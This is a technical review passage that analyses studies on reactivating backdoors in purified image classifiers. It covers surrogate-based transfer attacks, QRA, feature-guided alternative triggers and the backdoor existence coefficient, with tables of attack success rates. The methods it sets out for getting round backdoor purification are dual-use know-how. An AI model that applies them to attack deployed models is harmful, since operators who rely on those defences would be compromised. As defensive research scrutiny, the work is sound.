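Xiao and colleagues call their main setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the target model to train the generator but not to run the generator. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) uses the term in the same way, for attacks where the attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients, while training the generator and no access when applying it. QRA as published almost certainly belongs in this category.

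QRA's results are therefore more comparable with those of the white-box search for a universal trigger than with the query search results. The white-box search reached a mean ASR of 93.9% with a smaller bound of 0.05, compared with about 68% for QRA, but the two studies used different backdoors and mostly different defences. QRA's task is also harder because its perturbations must not affect clean images or the exactly purified model.

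The most plausible target for QRA is a purified model whose weights are public. An attacker could download it, train the generator on it and then attack a service that runs the same model. If the operator keeps the weights secret, the attacker has to train the generator on another purified version of the backdoored model, and mean ASR was only 32.1% when that version had been purified with a different defence.

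## Attacks prepared on other models

An operator can make a purified model harder to attack by keeping its weights secret and limiting the number of queries. The person who planted the backdoor can prepare the attack on surrogate models instead.

### Purifying copies of the backdoored network

In the transfer attack of Zhu and colleagues, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker purifies several copies of the backdoored network, each with a different method, to serve as surrogates.
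2. The attacker adds the original trigger to a set of images.
3. The attacker searches for one perturbation that makes all the copies give these images the target label.
4. To attack the operator's model, the attacker adds the trigger and the perturbation to a new image and submits it.

The search uses the same loss as the white-box search for a modified trigger, summed over the surrogates f₁ to f_M:

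min over Δ of Σᵢ L(Δ; fᵢ), subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ.

Here L(Δ; fᵢ) is the total loss over the triggered images on surrogate fᵢ. The attacker has every surrogate's weights, so projected gradient descent works as before.

Summing the losses across surrogates steers the search towards perturbations that work reasonably well on all of them. Suppose one perturbation gives the target label probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05 on three surrogates, while another gives it 0.70 on each. The cross-entropy part of the loss is 3.02 for the first and 1.07 for the second, so the attacker prefers the second. This is useful because a perturbation that fails on one purified copy may well fail on the target model too.

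The attacker would learn little by computing the perturbation on the backdoored network itself, because the original trigger already works there. If the network gives the target label a probability of 0.999, the cross-entropy loss is only about 0.001, and the search has almost nothing to improve. The trigger fails on a purified copy, so the attacker can use that copy to learn how to change the trigger.

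An attacker could instead start the search from clean images, without the trigger, since universal perturbations computed on backdoored networks often lead to the target label. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Min and colleagues report testing perturbations made directly on the unpurified network, so it is unclear how much purifying copies helps the attacker.

### Results on image classifiers

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on the same CIFAR-10 models as in their white-box and query experiments. They divided the six purification methods into a weak group (Neural Cleanse, NAD and i-BAU) and a strong group (FT-SAM, SAU and FST). For each backdoor, they computed one perturbation on the three models in the weak group and tested it on those in the strong group, then did the reverse. The attacker therefore never used a model purified with the same method as the target.

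The attacker had 5,000 triggered images, five times as many as in the white-box experiment, and the perturbation's ℓ2 norm could be at most 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a norm of 1 changes each value by about 0.018, roughly a third of the white-box limit of 0.05. But an ℓ2 bound allows larger changes to fewer values, such as changing every value in a 3-by-3-pixel square by 0.19.

The table summarises the ASR over the seven backdoors.

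| Target's purification method | Surrogates | Mean ASR (%) | Median ASR (%) | Lowest ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Strong group | 99.16 | 99.76 | 95.43 (BadNets) |
| NAD | Strong group | 99.51 | 99.84 | 98.42 (BadNets) |
| i-BAU | Strong group | 85.18 | 97.90 | 20.44 (SSBA) |
| SAU | Weak group | 80.55 | 90.17 | 15.56 (Input-Aware) |
| FST | Weak group | 70.33 | 80.09 | 21.79 (Trojan) |

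FT-SAM is missing because its transfer figures in the preprint duplicate the white-box figures for i-BAU.

It is hard to tell which of the two columns is wrong. The query results suggested that the transfer column was, but the other transfer results suggest that the white-box column is. The duplicated ASR for Input-Aware is only 21.78%, and the perturbation used on FT-SAM did similarly badly on SAU. The transfer attack also reached 99.77% on Input-Aware after i-BAU, and it would be odd for an attacker who could read that model's weights to reach only 21.78%. If the white-box column is wrong, the white-box attack no longer has any clear failures.

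The original trigger still worked on some of the remaining targets, which made them easy to attack. But purification had reduced ASR to below 10% on 26 of the 35 models in the table. On these 26, the transfer attack raised mean ASR from 2.1% to 82.6%, so weak purification accounts for little of its success.

### Where transfer failed

The attack reached at least 76% on 31 of the 35 models and stayed below 25% on the other four, a split that the means do not show. The next table compares those four failures with the results of the query search.

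| Model | Original trigger (%) | Transfer (%) | Queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSBA after i-BAU | 2.89 | 20.44 | 70.71 |
| Input-Aware after SAU | 1.26 | 15.56 | 22.26 |
| Blended after FST | 0.20 | 24.07 | 82.97 |
| Trojan after FST | 8.93 | 21.79 | 80.47 |

On three of these models, the query search exceeded 70%, although under a different perturbation bound. Effective perturbations therefore probably existed, but the attacker did not find them using the surrogates.

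Poor surrogates may explain the result for Blended. Its ASR was still 99.76% after Neural Cleanse and 47.64% after NAD, so the attacker had little to correct on two of the three surrogates. This can't explain the result for Trojan, because its original trigger worked on less than 6% of images on each surrogate.

The perturbations themselves were also useful in some cases. On the SAU model, the one for Blended reached 93.36% and the one for Trojan 83.67%. The pattern was reversed for Input-Aware, with 95.28% on FST and 15.56% on SAU. Whether a perturbation transfers seems to depend on the target, in a way the attacker can't easily predict.

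The perturbation is the same for every image, so the attacker would need only a few dozen queries to tell an ASR of 20% from one of 80%. If the attack fails, an attacker who can make more queries can turn to the query search. With Neural Cleanse and FT-SAM excluded, transfer did better than the query search on 24 of 28 models, and all four exceptions are in the table above. On FST, transfer's largest gain over the query search was for LF, where the query search reached an ASR of 1.16% and transfer reached 80.09%.

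### Strong and weak surrogates

Zhu and colleagues note that perturbations made on the strong group worked even better on the weak group than the white-box attack did. They warn that attackers could simulate strong defences to get better surrogates.

The comparison with white-box access is not quite fair, because the transfer attacker had more images and a different kind of bound. Someone with the target's weights could also use the transferred perturbation, so white-box access can't really be a disadvantage. The result suggests that the white-box experiment did not find the best available perturbations.

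The results also leave uncertain whether strong defences make better surrogates. Each perturbation was tested only on models in the opposite group, and the models in the weak group may be easier to attack. Separating the two explanations would require testing perturbations from both groups on the same targets.

### Why QRA transfers less well

QRA's mean attack success rate fell from roughly 68% to 32.1% when Min and colleagues prepared the attack on models purified with one method and tested it on models purified with the others.

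The transfer attack of Zhu and colleagues lost far less. On NAD, SAU and FST, it had a mean ASR of 83.5%, compared with 95.0% for the white-box attack. The two studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Purified models used to prepare the attack | Three | One |
| Perturbation | One pattern for all images | Computed for each image by a generator |
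| Images used | 5,000 triggered | 500 triggered and 500 clean |
| Bound | ℓ2 norm of 1 | 16/255 per pixel value |
| Penalty for fooling an exactly purified model | No | Yes |

The bound is probably not the cause. Changing every value by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3.5, so QRA could make a considerably larger total change to the image than the other attack could. But QRA could not concentrate that change on a few pixels, and no one has compared the two attacks under the same bound.

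The number of surrogates probably matters more. A generator trained against a single purified model can exploit peculiarities of that model, because nothing in its objective discourages this. An attacker could instead train the generator against several purified models at once, much as Zhu and colleagues do for a single pattern. Min and colleagues think QRA's transfer could be improved considerably but leave this to future work.

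QRA's penalty may be just as important. Ordinary adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks trained for the same task. Zhu and colleagues do nothing to exclude these perturbations, so part of their attack's success may have little to do with the backdoor. The penalty discourages perturbations that fool the exactly purified model. That model comes from the same backdoored network as the other purified models, so a perturbation that leaves its predictions correct may also be less likely to fool the others.

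The 32.1% figure may be closer to how much the remains of a backdoor contribute to transfer if the penalty is the main cause, but it mostly reflects a weak attack if the main cause is the single surrogate. Neither study tests these possibilities separately. The most direct test would be to run QRA with several surrogates, with and without the penalty. Applying Zhu and colleagues' transferred perturbations to clean models would also help, since their main comparison with clean models covers only the white-box and query attacks.

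### Shared starting weights

The surrogates and the target in these experiments all began as the same backdoored network. Purification often involves only brief further training. Min and colleagues, for instance, trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs on the full training set, then purified them with i-BAU or FT-SAM for 20 epochs on a small set of clean images. The purified models probably still share many internal features, so a perturbation that works on one may also work on the others.

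Min and colleagues provide some evidence for this similarity. They take two models with weights W₀ and W₁ and mix them in varying proportions:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁, with t between 0 and 1.

They then test the mixed models on triggered images and measure the backdoor error (1 − ASR). If the error changes little across the mixed models, they regard the two original models as lying in the same loss basin, a connected region of weights with similar behaviour. A sharp change indicates a barrier between basins.

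"Reactivating Purified Backdoors Through the Input Alone" reports that the backdoor error stayed high throughout when an exactly purified model was mixed with models purified by other methods, and concludes that the purified models share a basin. It also reports clear barriers between the backdoored model and the purified ones, but almost none on clean images, which suggests that purification leaves the network's ordinary classification largely unchanged.

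This is consistent with ordinary adversarial examples, which usually transfer more easily between similar networks. But the evidence is indirect, because the test used the original trigger. All the purified models ignore that trigger, and models that ignore the same pattern won't necessarily respond to the same new one. Another reason for caution is that QRA transferred only modestly, even though its targets also shared their starting weights with the model it was prepared on.

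The FST results are similarly inconclusive. FST resets the final layer, so its models share less with the surrogates, and they had the lowest mean ASR in the transfer experiment. But that mean is low because of Blended and Trojan, and the mean ASR on the other five backdoors was 89.3%.

Shared weights also affect who can carry out the attack. An attacker who distributed the backdoored network has its weights and can purify copies of it, but one who only poisoned a public dataset lacks them because the victim trained the network. Five of the seven backdoors in Zhu and colleagues' experiments (all except Input-Aware and WaNet) need only poisoned data. An attacker without the victim's weights would have to train a substitute network on the same data, with different starting weights and perhaps a different architecture, and purify that.

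Zhu and colleagues also attacked PreAct-ResNet18 with perturbations made on three other architectures (WideResNet28-2, ResNet18 and VGG19-BN), apparently with some success. These networks can't start from the target's weights, so this test is closer to the situation of an attacker who only poisoned the data. It covers only BadNets and Blended. The high success rates in the main experiment apply most directly to an attacker who supplied the network.

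## New triggers that do not resemble the original

The attacks described so far all add the original trigger to an image and then modify the result. Abad and colleagues start from a clean image and search for an alternative trigger that does not resemble the original but produces the same backdoor behaviour. If such triggers exist, a defender who teaches a model to ignore the original trigger may leave other ways to activate the backdoor.

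Researchers had already found alternative triggers for unpurified models. Qiao (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, treats the original trigger as one point in a distribution of patterns that activate the backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made new triggers partly by hand. They added random noise and a denoiser to a poisoned classifier to make its adversarial examples easier for people to interpret. They then computed adversarial examples with large changes, and patches of unusual colour appeared in the images. A person cropped a patch, or copied its colour, to make a 30-by-30-pixel trigger.

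Sun and colleagues made their patches without the original trigger or the training data. On a classifier with five ImageNet classes, their best patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.20%, compared with 72.60% for the original trigger. Their patches are conspicuous and work on many images, whereas Abad and colleagues compute a faint perturbation for each image and also test it on purified models.

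### The backdoor direction

A classifier turns an image into a list of internal features and then calculates class scores from them. In the two networks that Abad and colleagues use, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, the list has 512 numbers. Let φ(x) be the features of image x. The attacker takes a set of clean images, adds the original trigger to copies of them, and averages the features of each group. The backdoor direction d is the difference between the two averages, divided by its length:

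d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

Suppose a network has only two features. Two clean images have features (0, 2) and (2, 2), and adding the trigger changes these to (3, 7) and (5, 5). The average is (1, 2) without the trigger and (4, 6) with it, so the average shift is (3, 4). Dividing this shift by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). The trigger shifts the individual images by (3, 5) and (3, 3), so d is the direction of the average shift and doesn't exactly match the direction for either image.

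Abad and colleagues tested the direction d on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. They moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along d by increasing fractions of the distance that the trigger would have moved them. The mean probability of the target label rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% at 0.6 of the distance and nearly 100% at the full distance. The direction therefore captures enough of the trigger's effect to change the label. But the researchers edited the features directly, so the test doesn't show that a small change to the pixels can produce the same movement.

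The attacker needs the original trigger to calculate d, although the finished attack doesn't use it. The trigger has much less effect on a purified model, so the two averages may be close together, and dividing by a small difference magnifies noise. The person who planted the backdoor could calculate d on the original backdoored network instead, provided that purification hasn't changed the features too much.

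### The feature-guided attack

The feature-guided attack (FGA) searches for a perturbation δ that makes the model output the target label t and also moves the image's features along d. The attacker minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) − β · A(x + δ), with no pixel value changing by more than ε.

L is the usual cross-entropy loss, A measures movement along the backdoor direction, and β sets the weight given to A. Abad and colleagues normally set β to 1.

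A simple measure of movement along d is the dot product A = d · (φ(x + δ) − φ(x)). In the two-feature example, a perturbation that shifts an image's features by (3, 4) scores 5. One that shifts them by (4, −3) moves them just as far but scores 0, because the shift is at right angles to d.

The attacker solves the problem with PGD, moving each pixel value by 2/255 per step. The only change from an ordinary targeted attack is that the gradient includes the second term.

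For example, raising a pixel value of 0.500 might increase the cross-entropy loss at a rate of 0.3 and A at a rate of 0.5. With β at 1, the gradient of the whole objective is then 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the attacker raises the value to about 0.508. Without the A term, the attacker would lower it to 0.492.

Most configurations passed 80% ASR within 50 of the 200 steps, and steps beyond 100 added little. The attack needs white-box access because both terms require gradients and the second also requires the internal features. Each perturbation is specific to one image and one model. Abad and colleagues leave universal alternative triggers and transfer to other models for future work.

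### The existence theorem

Abad and colleagues prove that alternative triggers exist and call them "an inevitable consequence of backdoor training". The existence argument depends on the backdoor being robust, meaning that a triggered image keeps the target label when someone changes it slightly. Let π(x) be image x with the original trigger. The argument then takes three steps:

1. By robustness, there is some distance η > 0 such that the model gives the target label to every image within η of π(x).
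2. Choose any non-zero change v smaller than η, and define a new trigger function π′(x) = π(x) + v.
3. The model gives π′(x) the target label, and π′ differs from π, so π′ is another trigger.

The assumption is fairly weak. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so if the target label clearly has the highest score on an image, it will still have the highest score after a small enough change. But the conclusion is also weak, because the new trigger may be almost identical to the old one. The argument doesn't show that a dissimilar trigger exists, that one lies within a given distance of the clean image, or that any of them still works after purification. It also applies to adversarial examples on a clean model, since a slightly altered adversarial example usually still works.

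The range of triggers that work depends partly on the attacker. *BELT* (2023) uses the term "fuzzy triggers" for patterns close to the original that also activate a backdoor, and presents a training method that suppresses them so that the backdoor can evade defences. Alternative triggers may therefore be rare near the original in a backdoor trained this way, even if the theorem guarantees that they exist.

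Abad and colleagues give another reason to expect dissimilar triggers. The network compresses its input, so many different changes to the pixels can produce the same change in the features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which the network reduces to 512 features. If the features depended linearly on the pixels, there would be at least 2,560 independent ways to alter an image without affecting its features. An attacker could add any of these changes to the original trigger, within the valid pixel range, and the model would respond identically. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only an indication of how much a trigger could vary.

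The last layer explains why such a change should produce the target label. It calculates the target label's score by multiplying the features by a list of weights, w. Suppose the trigger moves one image's features by λd + r, where r is the part peculiar to that image. The score then rises by

λ(w · d) + w · r.

With 512 features, r will probably be almost at right angles to w, which makes the second term small. Abad and colleagues assume that the trigger moves the features far along d and that w has a large component in that direction, so the first term is large. Any other perturbation that moves the features the same way should raise the score by about the same amount.

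This also suggests how a backdoor could survive purification. In the two-feature example, let w be (1, 1). The original trigger shifts the features by (3, 4), which raises the target score by 7. If a defender trains the network until the trigger shifts the features by only (0.3, 0.4), the score rises by 0.7 and the trigger fails. But the weights w may not have changed, in which case a new pattern that shifts the features by (3, 4) would still raise the score by 7. Because their attack succeeds on purified models, Abad and colleagues infer that this happens. Reporting w · d before and after each defence would have given more direct evidence.

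### Results before purification

The experiments cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes, with images of the same size) and TinyImageNet (200 classes, with 64-by-64-pixel images). Abad and colleagues started with both networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for up to 20 epochs, planting BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors. The resulting models were not very accurate. ResNet-18 classified 78.90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 94% for Min and colleagues' backdoored model.

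The next table gives the ASR on unpurified models with 10% of the training images poisoned, averaged over the two networks. The alternative triggers had a bound of 32/255.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10, original (%) | CIFAR-10, alternative (%) | CIFAR-100, original (%) | CIFAR-100, alternative (%) | TinyImageNet, original (%) | TinyImageNet, alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.8 | 99.6 | 95.1 | 96.3 | 99.8 | 89.7 |
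| Blend | 85.5 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 94.7 | 84.5 | 98.3 |
| WaNet | 62.0 | 100.0 | 54.5 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 92.8 |
| Input-Aware | 89.7 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 67.1 |

On unpurified models at this bound, the alternative triggers had a mean ASR of 93.4%, compared with 85.0% for the originals, so a headline figure of over 90% is fair as an average. ASR exceeded 90% on 18 of the 24 models, and five of the six exceptions are on TinyImageNet. The lowest ASR was 63.44%, for Input-Aware on ResNet-18. Much of the advantage over the original triggers comes from WaNet, whose original trigger never worked well on the CIFAR models.

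Despite the name, these patterns may not always differ from the original triggers. The BadNets trigger is a white 3-by-3-pixel square, and a perturbation of at most 32/255 is too small to produce one on a dark background. The Blend trigger is a picture of Hello Kitty mixed in at a strength of 0.2, which changes a pixel by at most 51/255. A perturbation within the 32/255 limit could reproduce that picture at more than half its original strength, and the objective would reward this if it moved the features along d.

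Abad and colleagues measured how similar triggered images are to clean ones, not how similar alternative triggers are to the original ones. They used two measures, SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares the local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. On CIFAR-10, SSIM for alternative triggers was about 0.25 at a bound of 8/255 and still about 0.2 at 32/255. LPIPS compares the images' features in a separate network and equals 0 when the images are identical. It stayed at about 0.13. Abad and colleagues conclude from the low LPIPS values that the triggers are stealthy.

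These figures are odd because a fourfold increase in the bound should normally affect both measures clearly, and a perturbation of 8/255 shouldn't reduce SSIM to 0.25. Something other than the perturbation, such as a mismatch in scaling between the two sets of images, may account for most of the measured difference.

### Results after unlearning

Abad and colleagues first tested trigger-aware unlearning, their version of exact purification. They fine-tuned each backdoored model for five epochs, with the original trigger on 10% of the images. This reduced the original trigger's ASR to about chance, except on Input-Aware, where part of the backdoor remained. Alternative triggers computed before unlearning often still worked, especially at larger bounds. Recomputing them on the purified model produced strong attacks again.

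They then tried using the alternative triggers for unlearning. They computed perturbations bounded by 8/255, fine-tuned the model on the perturbed images with correct labels, and ran the attack again. The table shows the new attack's mean ASR over the four backdoors and two networks.

| Dataset | Bound 8/255 (%) | Bound 16/255 (%) | Bound 32/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.8 | 89.3 | 96.3 |
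| CIFAR-100 | 57.6 | 80.7 | 92.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 45.4 | 69.2 | 87.7 |

The success rate depends heavily on the bound. At 32/255 the attack passed 90% on 20 of the 24 models, but at 8/255 on only seven, six of them on CIFAR-10. Input-Aware was again the hardest to attack. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, its ASR was 10.39% at 8/255, about chance level, and 73.75% at 32/255.

Abad and colleagues regard Input-Aware as a partial exception to the failure of this defence, because unlearning reduced the ASR of its alternative triggers to near chance on some models. But unlearning probably contributed little to the low ASR on ResNet-18. Before any defence, plain targeted PGD reached only 22.34% at 8/255 on the corresponding backdoored CIFAR-10 model, so the defence had little to remove.

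They attribute the general failure to the breadth of the backdoor, since suppressing one alternative trigger leaves others for the attack to find. The failure could also come from training on a fixed set of perturbations, because teaching a network to resist adversarial perturbations usually requires computing new ones as the weights change. A network trained on a fixed set can learn to classify those images correctly but remain vulnerable to new perturbations, whether or not it has a backdoor.

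### Results after BAN and NAD

Abad and colleagues also tested two defences that don't need the trigger. The first, *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), perturbs the network's weights instead of its input. The defender multiplies each neuron's weights by a factor close to 1, choosing the factors that cause the most errors on clean images. Xu and colleagues observe that this noise pushes a backdoored network's predictions towards the target label, while a clean network's errors are spread more evenly. The defender then fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the noise. In Xu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiments, this cut the mean ASR of five backdoors from 99.32% to 2.21%.

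The other defence is NAD, which trains the network to match a teacher's attention maps. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) compute these maps by summing the squared activations of all the channels in a layer. Their teacher is a copy of the backdoored network after ordinary fine-tuning, and they report a fall in mean ASR from 99.04% to 7.22%. Abad and colleagues used a better teacher, which they trained on unpoisoned data.

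The results cover only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor | Original after BAN (%) | Alternative after BAN (%) | Original after NAD (%) | Alternative after NAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blend | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-Aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

The original triggers performed at about chance level on seven of the eight models. The exception is Input-Aware after BAN, which Xu and colleagues had reduced to 1.48%. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 epochs instead of the 25 in the original experiments, so they may have tested a weaker version of the defence.

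The alternative triggers had a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 81.1% after BAN and 73.9% after NAD, and none reached 90%. Before purification, the mean for the same network and dataset was 97.9% at a bound of 32/255. If the bound was the same after purification, both defences lowered the ASR by 7 to 36 percentage points, depending on the backdoor.

It is unclear whether the bound was the same, because Abad and colleagues don't state it with these results. The default in their appendix is 8/255, but that bound would imply that purification made Input-Aware much easier to attack, since plain PGD reached only 22.34% at 8/255 on the unpurified model. A bound of 32/255 fits the Input-Aware figures better, but success at 32/255 is much weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than success at 8/255.

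### What counts as the backdoor region

Abad and colleagues attribute their results to a "backdoor region" in feature space, which purification leaves intact and alternative triggers reach. At one point they define this region as all feature vectors that the model classifies as the target label. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the target label is airplane, so the region includes the features of every ordinary airplane photograph that the model recognises. A clean model has such a region too. Under this definition, any perturbation that produces the target label has reached the backdoor region, so an attack's success isn't evidence that it used the backdoor.

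Elsewhere they draw a narrower distinction, between attacks that make a model classify a cat as a dog through the backdoor and attacks that do so by giving the image features typical of dogs. They state that FGA ensures the use of the backdoor. But the objective rewards movement along d without requiring it, so a perturbation that lowers the cross-entropy loss enough can succeed with little or no such movement. Movement along d isn't conclusive evidence of the backdoor either, because the features of real airplanes may also lie partly in that direction. The interpolation test has the same limitation, since moving the features towards those of ordinary airplanes should also raise the probability of the target label.

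Plain targeted PGD uses the same cross-entropy loss as FGA, but without the reward for following d. On ResNet-18 at a bound of 32/255, it beat FGA on 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and backdoor and tied on the other (WaNet on CIFAR-10, where both reached 100%). Its mean ASR was 93.7%, compared with 92.3% for FGA. According to the appendix, PGD used 20 steps and FGA used 200.

Abad and colleagues suggest that guidance becomes more valuable on larger images, because plain PGD struggled on TinyImageNet at small bounds. Their other results give little support for this. At 8/255, plain PGD reached 34.49% on BadNets and 50.56% on WaNet, while FGA reached 34.32% and 50.94% on the versions of those models that had undergone unlearning with alternative triggers. The models aren't identical, but there is no sign of an advantage from guidance.

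They also contrast FGA's 100% on WaNet with the 1.03% of images that untargeted PGD moved to the target label, and present the gap as the main advantage of their method. Untargeted PGD optimizes only for a wrong prediction, so it usually ends at whichever incorrect label is easiest to reach. The comparison shows that this was rarely the target label. It is not evidence for the value of the backdoor direction, since targeted PGD also reached 100%.

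FGA's guidance moved features further along d than plain PGD did in every setting, and the gap was largest at β = 10, the highest weight tested. Even so, the two attacks had similar alignment with d and similar ASR. Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor region is large enough for different search methods to reach it.

That is plausible, because any search for the target label should tend to find a direction that strongly raises the target score, even without information about the backdoor. But the region is defined so broadly that the conclusion is true of any two successful attacks. A narrower definition, such as features closer to those of triggered images than to those of ordinary airplanes, would make the conclusion testable. Researchers could then count how many perturbed images are closer to each group and compare the result with the same attack on clean models.

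## Does reactivation use the original backdoor?

When a purified model gives a perturbed image the target label, the perturbation may have reactivated a part of the backdoor that survived purification. Or it may be an ordinary adversarial perturbation that would have worked just as well on a model without a backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) alone can't distinguish these explanations, because both lead to the same label.

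Both can also be partly true. Suppose the target label's score on an image has to rise by 7 before the model outputs that label. The original trigger raised the score by 9 before purification but raises it by only 2 afterward, so the attacker's perturbation has to supply the remaining 5. On a clean model, where the trigger does nothing, the perturbation would have to supply all 7. If the perturbation bound allows a rise of 10, the attack succeeds on both models, and its success doesn't show whether the backdoor contributed. With a bound that allows a rise of only 6, the attack succeeds on the purified model but not on the clean one.

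The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Test | If the backdoor contributes | If the perturbation is an ordinary adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same attack on a clean model | Lower ASR, especially at small bounds | Similar ASR |
| Attack the purified model with a different target label | Lower ASR | Similar ASR |
| Start from an unrelated trigger | Lower ASR | Similar ASR |
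| Compare activations with those in the backdoored model | Close match | No particular match |

In the main reactivation experiments, the researchers used a single target label and did not test unrelated triggers. The evidence on whether reactivation uses the original backdoor therefore comes mostly from internal activations and clean models.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu and colleagues devised the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) to measure how much of a backdoor remains inside a purified model. It compares the model's backdoor-related activations with those of the original backdoored model, on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. The calculation has three steps:

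1. For each neuron in the backdoored model, the researchers measure how much its activation changes when they add the trigger to an image. Zheng and colleagues introduced this measure, called trigger-activated change, in 2022. The researchers select the most affected neurons in each layer, along with the neurons at the same positions in the purified and clean models.
2. They run triggered images through all three models and compare the selected neurons' activations, layer by layer, using centered kernel alignment (CKA).
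3. They rescale each layer's result so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, then average over the layers.

CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures whether two sets of neurons respond to the same images in a similar pattern. Let X be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same table for another model. After subtracting each column's mean, the simplest version is

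CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. If each model has only one selected neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons' activations.

The following invented example has one such neuron and three triggered images.

| Model | Activations | After subtracting the mean | CKA with the backdoored model |
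|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Purified | 1, 1, 4 | −1, −1, 2 | 0.75 |
| Clean | 1, 3, 2 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.25 |

For the purified model, the numerator is (1 + 0 + 2)² = 9 and the denominator is 6 × 2 = 12, which gives 0.75. The layer's score is then

(0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.67,

so this layer is two thirds of the way from the clean model to the backdoored one.

Zhu and colleagues found that the BEC stayed high after purification, even when the original trigger's ASR had fallen almost to zero. They conclude that the backdoors are still present but dormant. The BEC was high for FST and relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU. They suggest that these three methods alter the features more because their objectives resemble adversarial training, whereas FST mainly interrupts the backdoor by resetting the final layer.

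"Reactivating Purified Backdoors Through the Input Alone" also plots activations from the last four convolutional layers, sorting the neurons by how strongly the trigger affected them in the backdoored model. The purified model showed a similar pattern to the backdoored one, with strong activations in the same neurons.

### Inherited weights and the limits of the BEC

Purification starts from the backdoored network and may change many of its weights only slightly. The purified model's activations could therefore resemble the backdoored model's even if the backdoor were gone. The clean model in the BEC doesn't control for this unless it shares that history.

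The choice of neurons makes the problem worse. Neuron 17 in a purified model is a modified version of neuron 17 in the backdoored model, but neuron 17 in a separately trained clean model may do something completely different. Comparing neurons at the same positions then lowers the clean model's similarity to the backdoored model and raises the BEC of any model derived from the backdoored one.

It would be useful to calculate the BEC for an exactly purified model, which has learned the correct labels for images with the real trigger. That model inherits the same weights, so a high BEC would suggest that the score largely measures what models share because of their common origin. Zhu and colleagues did not test exact purification. They could also calculate the score from clean images, since a similar result without any trigger would point to inherited features.

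Another difficulty is that CKA subtracts each neuron's average activation. If the purified neuron in the example responded with 11, 11 and 14 instead of 1, 1 and 4, its CKA would still be 0.75. But a trigger may work largely by shifting a neuron's activation by a similar amount on every image. Because the BEC uses only triggered images, subtracting the average removes this shift. A defence could in principle eliminate the shift, and much of the backdoor with it, without changing the BEC.

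Overall scale has no effect either. Activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 also give 0.75, although responses this weak might not affect the label. The plotted activations do show how strongly the neurons respond, but they are only a visual comparison and don't show whether the responses influence the model's output.

#### Correlation with attack success

If the BEC measures what an attacker can revive, it should predict how well reactivation works. For each backdoor, Zhu and colleagues calculated the correlation between the BEC and white-box ASR across the purification methods, and they report that it was strong in most cases. They propose using the BEC as an indicator of a model's security.

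These correlations are fairly weak support, since each covers at most six purification methods. With six pairs of values, two unrelated quantities have a correlation above 0.8 or below −0.8 about one time in twenty. Some of the pairs are also uninformative if the calculation includes Neural Cleanse, which apparently left four of the seven backdoored models unchanged. An unchanged model automatically has a BEC of 1 and a very high ASR.

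The differences in ASR can also be small. For BadNets, white-box ASR ranged only from 93.10% to 97.93% across the six methods, so even a perfect correlation would explain a difference of less than five percentage points.

Adversarial training could also produce the correlation between the BEC and the ASR without any surviving backdoor. It changes a network's features, which should lower the BEC, and makes adversarial perturbations harder to find, which should lower the ASR.

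A low BEC doesn't guarantee that a model will resist reactivation. SAU had a relatively low score, but white-box attacks still reached a mean ASR of 91.48%. FT-SAM's score was also relatively low, yet its white-box ASR of 95.97% was almost the same as the 96.49% for FST, which had a high score. Either the BEC doesn't measure an important part of the backdoor, or the attacker doesn't need much of the backdoor to succeed.

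#### Comparison with an ordinary universal attack

In their NeurIPS presentation, Zhu and colleagues compare three attacks: the original trigger, their modified trigger, and a general universal perturbation that doesn't start from the trigger. They report that the original and modified triggers produce very similar activations, as measured by CKA, and that both differ significantly from the general perturbation. The comparison covers BadNets and Blended backdoors on models purified with i-BAU and FT-SAM.

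This result is consistent with a revived backdoor, but the inputs partly explain it. An image with the modified trigger contains the original trigger, while an image with the general perturbation doesn't. Some similarity in the activations is therefore likely even if the trigger doesn't affect the label. Measuring the same similarity in a clean model would show how much comes from the shared pattern.

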